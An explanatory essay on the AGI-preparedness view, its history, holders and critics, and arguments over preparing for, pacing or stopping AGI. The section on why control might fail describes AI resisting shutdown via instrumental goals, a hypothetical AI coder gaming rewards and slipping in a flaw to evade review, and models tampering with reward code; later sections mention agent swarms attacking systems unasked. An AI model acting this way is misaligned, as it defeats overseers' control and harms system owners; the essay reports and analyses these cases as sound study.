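# The AGI-preparedness view and the claim that it serves AI companies

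## What is the AGI-preparedness view?

The AGI-preparedness view is the belief that people can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), perhaps soon, and that society must act in advance to make it safe and keep it under control. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few mathematicians and philosophers held this belief decades ago. Today it is held by the heads of several leading AI companies, some of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and activists who want those companies stopped. Critics say the belief serves the companies, whatever its other holders intend. Part of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "AGI" to mean different things.

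### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" is older than the companies that now use it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. He later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without thinking like a person, but not if employers had no use for it, however intelligent it was. Because a lot of valuable work is physical, AGI on a strict reading would probably need to be able to do physical work too.

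*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and speed, from a standard theory used in human intelligence testing, and give each a tenth of the total score. An AI that reaches 100% is AGI. In October 2025 they put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, but GPT-5's results still show how much this definition differs from OpenAI's, because the model scored zero for storing new long-term memories while customers were paying for it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and wrote that they were measuring "human-level AI", as distinct from AI that can run an economy.

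Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten mental faculties, including social understanding and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. But they would measure performance by giving the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then seeing where the AI ranks. An AI above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample. One in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. So two cognitive definitions with similar lists can still give different results for whether AGI has arrived.

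AGI has also been defined by profit rather than intelligence. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a news report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main backer, tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly this meaning in 2014, and many people who worry about AGI do so mainly because they expect superintelligence to follow it. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general, so "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in a recent federal document may refer to any kind of AI, including simple systems.

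### Four claims in one

The preparedness view bundles together four claims:

1. AGI is achievable.
2. It may come soon.
3. Its effects would be very large.
4. What people do beforehand can change the outcome.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender reject the most basic one. They call AGI "a vague signifier" and deny that it refers to any particular technology now in prospect. If they are right, the other three claims have no definite subject.

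Someone else might think AGI is possible but a century away. That person could share all the long-run worries and still see no reason to hurry. The second claim is weaker than it often sounds, though, because it requires only a serious chance that AGI will arrive early. A forecaster who gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving within ten years can accept the claim while expecting that AGI won't arrive by then.

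How large the effects would be is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how AGI is defined. Very large effects follow almost automatically from OpenAI's definition, since a machine that outperforms people at most paid work would upend that work. They don't follow as readily from the cognitive definition. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or how AI will spread through the economy. An AI could score 100% and still be too expensive to change much, or firms could take decades to reorganise around it.

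An optimist may reject the fourth claim because they expect things to go well without special effort, and a fatalist may reject it because they doubt that anyone could control such a machine, however early they started. A more modest objection is that AGI may differ so much from present systems that work done now will turn out to be useless. People who accept the claim disagree bitterly about which action to take.

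### How the belief spread

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set out much of the view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined such a machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, Good wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted the argument, including this condition, in the essay *Technological Singularity*.

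Good wanted people to build the machine quickly and also saw controlling it as a problem, which is close to what several AI companies say now. No such company existed in 1965, so the industry did not invent the belief, whatever use it has made of it since. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, and sceptics of the second claim can fairly cite it.

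Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the control problem to a much wider public. It argued that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. DeepMind was four years old by then, and OpenAI followed in December 2015. OpenAI's founders warned of the danger in their opening announcement, writing that it was "equally hard to imagine" how much human-level AI could damage society as how much it could benefit it. The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of the industry, quotes the line as evidence that hope and fear both support the same picture of an all-powerful AI.

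In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

The view reached mainstream journalism in March 2025, when two *New York Times* columnists covered it within ten days of each other. Ezra Klein interviewed President Biden's former AI adviser under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", and Kevin Roose wrote that powerful AI was coming and that people were not ready.

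In July of that year Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. In December Congress enacted a defence law that set up a committee with the same deadline, called the AI Futures Steering Committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who analysed the law, explain that senior officials are to use the committee to write policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including AGI, and for reducing its risks. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

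In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. But in Basu's (2026) summary, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The accord doesn't show that Washington has accepted the preparedness view, because a government can talk about preparation without accepting that anything very dangerous is coming.

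### Who holds it

AI companies are the most conspicuous holders of the view, which is odd because they are building the technology they warn about. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. It also argued that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, and that a company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. The worry may be entirely sincere, but OpenAI's reasoning supports doing what an ambitious technology company would want to do anyway, so the claim that the view serves AI companies fits this group of holders most naturally.

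Independent scientists who want regulation are a different case because they don't need AGI warnings to sell a product, though they may have reputations, grants or old friendships at stake. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since. Bengio runs a nonprofit, LawZero. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the standard way of designing AI, giving a machine a fixed goal and making it ever better at reaching it, is itself the danger. These scientists are not entirely separate from industry, however. Bengio's co-authors on *A Definition of AGI* include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as well as Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of companies' claims about their models.

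Campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want the companies stopped. A critic can hardly accuse them of spreading the belief for the industry's benefit, but can still argue that the industry benefits. The AI Now Institute claims that the people most vocal about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects) "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. The only source it gives for that sentence is a 2023 magazine article about Hinton's fears, so the accusation still needs evidence.

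### What the critics claim

The interest claim is that the preparedness view serves the interests of the companies building AI. It comes in four forms, which critics often run together:

- Selling: talk of AGI makes the companies' products look powerful and brings in investment.
- Regulation: it steers governments towards rules that suit the companies, or towards having no rules.
- Distraction: it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing.
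- Authority: it casts private companies as the proper guardians of humanity's future.

Hanna and Bender make several of these charges. They say that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies, and that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The authority charge is clearest in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). This theoretical paper describes how promises about a distant future, too vague to check, can sustain funding and belief for years.

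Each form can also mean three quite different things, and a good deal of the argument goes wrong because people slide between them.

"The belief benefits companies" is a claim about effects, which investment figures, lobbying records and opinion surveys could support or undermine. It could be true even if every executive in the industry were honest, just as an honest maker of smoke alarms profits from the belief that houses catch fire.

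"Companies spread the belief because it benefits them" is a claim about motive, which is much harder to test. For example, in April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, which predicted that what people do with AI will dwarf what they did with steam engines or electricity, and cautioned that a good outcome "is not guaranteed" (Altman, 2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that the principles gave much less weight to AGI and its long-term risks than the 2018 charter had, and much more to prosperity and the spread of power. But OpenAI still expected to work with governments and others to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further" (Euronews, 2026). A critic could conclude that the company toned down a slogan once it had products to sell and regulators to calm, while a sympathiser could conclude that it was responding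 to the AI that actually exists. heise online raised the possibility that looming regulation played a part. The principles are consistent with both explanations, as most public statements by a company would be.

Only evidence about AI can show whether the belief is false, and critics' writing needs the most scrutiny on this point. Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that AGI lacks "clear definition or technical feasibility" and then analyses talk of it as a kind of fiction. The analysis may explain very well how such talk attracts money, but it can't show that AGI is infeasible, because it assumes this from the start. If AGI turned out to be feasible, some of the statements it treats as fiction would have been forecasts.

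A person can accept some of the three readings without accepting all of them. For example, a campaigner who wants AI companies stopped can agree that warnings about AGI help the companies sell their products, suspect that the executives know this, and still think the warnings are true.

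## Why do its holders think society should prepare now?

The preparedness view requires only a serious chance of early AGI, so the case for acting now depends mostly on whether people might fail to control it and whether defences would take longer to build than any warning would allow. As with building a flood wall, starting early may be right even if the forecast date turns out to be wrong.

### Why AGI looks achievable

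Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety planning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They attribute most past progress in AI to more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s. They cite an outside analysis that found supplies of electricity, chips and data could sustain this growth until 2030. They would be surprised if further increases in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency stopped producing better AI, though they allow that it could happen.

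They also see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882, a gap at which the program should win almost every game. Chess is a narrow skill, but newer systems handle many kinds of task. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that AI must level off at human ability and found none. They fairly call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal", since failing to find a barrier is weak evidence that none exists. The record of recent models bears on the question more directly.

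Shah and colleagues think it plausible that by 2030 AI will match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They acknowledge that such forecasts have a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Surveys of AI researchers have asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The thirteen-year shift between the last two surveys may mean that researchers had learned a lot in a year, or that their answers were never very reliable.

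Holders are most anxious about time because AI might also speed up its own improvement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability was getting about ten times cheaper each year and the stock of hardware to run it on was growing two and a half times. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's faster growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little research, but once AI does as much as all human researchers combined, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

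MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In their cautious scenario it grows ten-million-fold. Even after allowing for slow laboratory experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow down. The gap between the two figures is so wide that errors of detail won't change the conclusion. It could still be wrong if copies of an AI turn out to be poor substitutes for human researchers, or if progress depends on experiments far more than they assume. Some economists expect a much smaller effect. Shah and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would raise American output by no more than 0.9% over ten years.

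### Why control might fail

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the standard argument before turning to its critics. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, so the goal they give a machine will probably differ from the one they intended. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Whatever its goal, the machine is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, gains resources, becomes more intelligent and stops anyone from changing the goal. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because they are steps towards something else. If people notice that the machine is doing the wrong thing and try to switch it off, it therefore has a reason to resist. If it has already improved itself far beyond human ability, they may not be able to stop it.

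Sceptics' strongest objection is to the step about instrumental goals. Staying switched on is useful for almost any purpose, but that doesn't show that a particular system will try to stay on, since its developers may be able to train it to accept shutdown. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Holders reply that a machine could understand what people want and still not pursue it. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment includes this case, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

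Shah and colleagues describe how training could produce such a system. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer whenever its code is accepted for use. Those rewards fit both the goal of writing good code and the goal of getting code accepted, and the AI may learn the second. At first it only takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. The company sees good results, gives the AI more permissions and checks it less. The AI then slips in a flaw that lets it release code without review, because this gets more of its code accepted.

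The story is invented, but some of its elements are real. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues report, researchers trained models in settings that rewarded minor cheating, such as flattering the user. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that calculated their reward. Shah and colleagues think that flawed rewards are very common and that AI will very likely learn to plan. They are much less sure that training will give AI harmful long-term goals. They had not seen this happen as of April 2025, and they put its likelihood somewhere between "very unlikely" and "plausible".

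An obedient AGI could be dangerous too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AGI that reliably does what its users want would create a substantial risk that some users will cause a catastrophe with it. They think many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals, which are meant to make it safer, plausibly increase this risk, although some possible techniques would not.

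### Why they would start before the danger is clear

With most technologies, people release the product, watch for problems and fix them. Shah and colleagues favour this approach for most risks from AI, because early rules can do more harm than good. They point to the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But trial and error only works if people survive the errors. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation.

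If people design precautions of this kind before they have good evidence about the danger, the precautions are more likely to be useless or counterproductive, but if they wait for that evidence, they may be too late. Shah and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

The timing problem is worse because institutions can't speed up as much as technology can. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn a subject, and terms of office last years however fast technology advances. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that biological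 risks might soon follow.

Some opportunities also disappear if society waits. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States and China could agree today that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the gains to a one-in-five chance of getting everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think society should prepare now for problems that will arrive before a superintelligence that could help solve them. For example, if a small group uses a moderately capable AI to seize a country, a later and better AI will probably belong to that group. They accept that some problems can be left to a well-behaved superintelligence. There is little point in people searching for drugs that AI will soon find far more quickly.

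Holders also think society should start early because it is uncertain when AGI will arrive. Suppose that a treaty takes eight years to negotiate, and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in five, fifteen or forty years. If negotiators start now, the treaty comes too late in one of the three cases. If they wait ten years, it comes too late in two. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare early preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire.

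The comparison with insurance slightly overstates the value of early work, because an insurance policy pays out whatever starts the fire, while a safety method designed for one kind of AI may be worthless for the next. Shah and colleagues respond by working on risks from abilities they can foresee and putting off other risks, including most of those from superintelligence. That is sensible if AI improves without sudden large jumps, which they think likely. If it does jump, the risks they put off could arrive before anyone has worked on them.

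### When preparation is worth its cost

The argument so far doesn't say how much anyone should spend. A simple rule for deciding is to prepare if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *r* is the fraction of that chance which preparation would remove, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of preparing. The left-hand side is the loss that preparation prevents on average.

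In an example with invented figures, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and preparation cuts it by a tenth, to 4.5%. The catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, very roughly the world's annual economic output, and preparation would cost $50 billion. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.10 × $100 trillion, or $500 billion, ten times the cost.

With figures like these, a person can be quite sceptical and still want to prepare. If the chance of catastrophe were only 0.5%, or if preparation removed only a hundredth of the risk, the benefit would still equal the cost. This is why holders often seem unmoved by the objection that AGI probably won't cause a disaster, even though many of them agree that it probably won't.

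Preparation is much harder to justify under this rule if it also speeds up AI development and so raises the underlying chance of catastrophe. Without preparation, the expected loss was 5% of $100 trillion, or $5 trillion. If preparing raises the underlying chance to 6%, safety work that cuts the chance by a tenth brings it down only to 5.4%. The world then spends $50 billion and its expected loss rises to $5.4 trillion. Even before counting that cost, the break-even point is an underlying chance of 5% divided by 0.9, or about 5.6%. Preparation therefore increases the expected loss if it raises the underlying chance by little more than half a percentage point.

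Work meant to prepare for AGI could easily speed up its development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which gives companies a reason to build more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry and improving its standards by example, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". MacAskill and Moorhouse even suggest speeding up some AI research on purpose. They think that if researchers find the easy improvements now, AI will have fewer left to find later, and the most dangerous period will go by more slowly. They may be right, but this is a strange precaution because it would look exactly like racing to outsiders.

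The cost also depends on the kind of preparation. Fifty billion dollars would pay for a great deal of research, but a slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. If a year's delay cost $2 trillion in lost benefits, it would have to remove 40% of the risk to be worthwhile, on the same figures. Anyone who expects AI to cure diseases soon, as Amodei does, should count that delay as a serious loss.

Another objection is that the rule can justify anything. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy a trillion worlds unless you hand over your wallet. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but if the imagined loss is large enough, the rule still implies that you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. It is a good objection to arguments that combine a tiny probability with an unlimited loss, partly because such arguments can support opposite conclusions. Someone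 could just as well imagine a tiny chance that AGI would save those worlds, and conclude that people should build it as fast as possible.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers that the probabilities given by people warning about AI are "very far from tiny", so the objection does not apply to them. The worked example supports this, since it uses a 5% chance and a finite loss. Price argues more broadly that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management had said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was closer to one in a hundred.

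But a large estimate isn't necessarily reliable. The *Challenger* engineers had worked on the rocket that failed, whereas nobody has yet studied an AGI that caused a catastrophe. Price admits that the link between expert and machine is looser for AI, and argues that people facing a new danger must rely on rough expert judgement. That is a strong reason to investigate the danger and take precautions that require little sacrifice. It isn't enough by itself to justify precautions that require great sacrifice, where it matters a good deal whether the true probability is 5% or 0.05%.

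### What preparation would involve

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the broadest range of proposals. They want democratic countries to share out data centres and chip production, so that no small group controls superintelligence, and they want governments to let civil servants use the best AI models. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for emergency action, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Researchers could also threaten to refuse work for reckless companies, though only while companies still need them. A government could want better-informed officials even if it doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, but other proposals, such as rules for settling distant star systems and legal rights for digital minds, depend on many more assumptions.

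Google DeepMind's plan is narrower and more technical. To prevent misuse, its staff test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out serious cyberattacks. If it can, they restrict access to it, monitor its use and protect it from theft. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose two defences. Developers first try to train the model to pursue the intended goals, with help from AI. For example, two copies of a model might look for flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. In case this fails, developers also limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as they would an untrustworthy employee. Shah and colleagues call this a research agenda with many open problems, and say governance matters at least as much.

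The misuse part of the plan follows the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of dangerous ability at which extra protections apply. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, can adopt such rules without waiting for a law. But its rules can't protect the public from a careless competitor. As Shah and colleagues note, a criminal blocked by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model.

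Some holders therefore want governments to make the rules binding. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal that developers of the most capable models publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Each developer would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to the company. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

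Others look for measures that would be worth having even if AGI came late or never. The post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for technology that would let rival countries verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and for work to help society recover from disruptions. It also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, to "buy more time to manage risks". Whether that last recommendation is low-regret depends on how China responds, because if China speeds up, the extra time disappears and both countries have faster AI.

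### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, turned the argument for preparing into an argument for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on developers to improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. Good described this process, called recursive self-improvement, in 1965. Anthropic had already published a report about it in June. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* judged that report arguably more important than the company's public dispute with the U.S.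 government that month. Amodei's second reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but the incident is evidence that agents can behave this way. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though the timetable is his own guess.

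He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team lasting access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares this to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
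- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do, so it needs government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and look for ways to verify that each side complies.

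The plan's steps fit together fairly well. Competitors are unlikely to trust each other's promises to slow down unless someone can check them, and a company that slows down alone may just lose its place to a less careful one. Karpf (2026), who objects to letting the industry regulate itself, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the plan. Other developers would bear some of the burden, and critics object that the plan suits Anthropic.

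Amodei argues that slowing down was right in 2026, though he thinks it made little sense in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause. In 2023, he says, researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant behaviour. He thinks that if a slowdown gave researchers even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of ability, they could use the time to greatly reduce the danger.

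This is a reasonable answer for laboratory research, but a much weaker one for laws, treaties and public debate, which take years and don't require a dangerous model to experiment on. Amodei himself says that pacing would give society more time to deliberate, and calls this "surely a good thing". More time would have been good in 2023 too, and if institutions move as slowly as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, those early years may have been especially valuable.

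### Build carefully, slow down or stop

People who accept these arguments still disagree about what to do. Some favor building AGI carefully, arguing that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better for cautious developers to be among the leaders. OpenAI's charter made a version of this argument in 2018. Amodei also argues for this approach, on the grounds that good practices spread through competition. When candidates take a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. His account is plausible, but he is defending his own strategy.

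Supporters of a slowdown worry that good practices won't spread fast enough. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the U.S. government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A government could build the capacity to slow research without yet deciding to use it. By November, Amodei wanted legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

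Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely, and they consider that reason enough to stop. Advocates of a stop want an international agreement to delay superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. They accept that this would mean giving up useful AI and, for the United States, a technological lead, because they think racing ahead is more dangerous.

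The two camps disagree mainly about whether careful companies raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A careful company can lower the risk by staying in the race if its rivals would build AGI just as fast without it, but it may raise the risk if its presence makes them go faster.

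## Is AGI a real and reachable target?

If AGI is a confused idea, or too distant to prepare for usefully, something other than evidence must explain why so many people believe in it, and critics point to self-interest. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero" and blames the excitement on arrogant technologists, grifters and widespread ignorance about knowledge and politics. Such an explanation is needed only if his estimate is roughly right. If AGI has a fair chance of arriving, people could believe in it because they have watched AI improve, and a critic would need separate evidence that money had influenced them.

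Critics raise three objections to AGI as a target: that the concept is too muddled to aim at, that present methods won't reach it, and that even very capable AI would change society slowly. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### Is the concept too muddled?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that AGI sets six "traps" for researchers. The most basic is that a shared word makes people think they share a goal. Co-author Eryk Salvaggio, in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), gives the example of Ezra Klein's *New York Times* interview about AGI. In his account, the two speakers began with a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. They then retreated to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems" and ended with systems that can replace people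 in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that a calculator could meet the last description.

Vagueness about what AGI means also leads to bad science. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that AI researchers have meant by "generality", including the variety of tasks a system can do, its performance on data it has never seen, and performance that people find surprising. A researcher who hasn't chosen among these can call almost any result a step towards AGI.

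The other traps concern how researchers choose goals. A definition of intelligence contains judgements about which abilities matter, even when it looks technical. Money and fashion can make a goal popular regardless of its merit. People who build a general tool can put off deciding what it is for. Because the largest models cost so much to train, a few companies choose the direction of research, while researchers in other disciplines and most of the people affected have little say.

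Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a more careful definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, but they doubt that any definition could rid the word of its hype. They also think that people want AGI as a goal because they want one grand project for the whole field, and that the field would do better with many specific ones.

These are good reasons not to organise research around AGI, but they don't show that nobody will build it. Someone in 1961 could have argued, perhaps correctly, that the Moon was a poor goal for American science, but astronauts still landed there eight years later.

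In 2025 the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller called AGI an unscientific myth based on three fallacies: that a machine's intelligence can be general, that machines can have goals and a will of their own, and that superior intelligence brings power over the world.

Mueller is right that no system is good at everything, but no person is either, and the usual definitions of AGI require only a roughly human range of abilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) answers this kind of objection with a joke paper from 2017, which used the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure. An AI could likewise be so far ahead of people that the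 choice of measure wouldn't matter. The analogy is weaker for AI near human level. Vagueness is therefore a serious problem for a contract or law that takes effect when AGI "arrives", but a much smaller one for the worry about machines far beyond human ability.

Mueller complains that believers treat machines like people, and many of them do talk loosely about what AI "wants". But the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on such talk. The AI agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident were a problem for the owners of the systems they attacked, whether or not the agents wanted anything. The incident doesn't show that AI has a lasting drive to survive or rule, so Mueller's complaint still applies to anyone who reads such a drive into it.

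His strongest point is about power. A computer that proves theorems in a locked room can't seize a power station without money, access or human helpers, and intelligence doesn't automatically supply them. But companies already give AI agents access to code, accounts and the internet because the agents are more useful that way. So whether intelligence leads to power depends a good deal on what people choose to connect AI to.

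Lindsay raises a related doubt. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn", and concludes that human judgement will remain essential in war and politics. He may be right, but his near-zero estimate is for one system that exceeds human cognition in *all* areas. That is a much higher bar than matching a well-educated adult, so part of his disagreement with people who expect AGI is about how to define it.

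### Can present methods reach it?

Hanna and Bender object that chatbots are good at one thing, predicting words from other words. They say talk of AGI makes this look like the ability to do science autonomously, fill gaps in social services or solve climate change.

They are right that fluent writing is weak evidence of any other ability. But the task used to train a system doesn't settle what the system can do. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced people who can do algebraic geometry. Similarly, a model that gets very good at predicting the next line of a proof may have learned something that works like mathematical skill. We can test this by giving it mathematics problems it hasn't seen.

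Another technical objection is that a system can't learn enough from text. A 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, notes in its chapter on AI with a physical body that writers leave out knowledge that everybody takes for granted. It adds that a system that only watches videos never learns how to act for itself. Yet the same chapter finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond (AAAI, 2025).

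Critics more often cite the report's survey of 475 AI researchers, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. So most didn't depend on an AI company for their salary, though academics also tend to have less access to the newest models. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may also describe a group smaller than 475 and more interested in the topic. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example, and the report warns about self-selection there.

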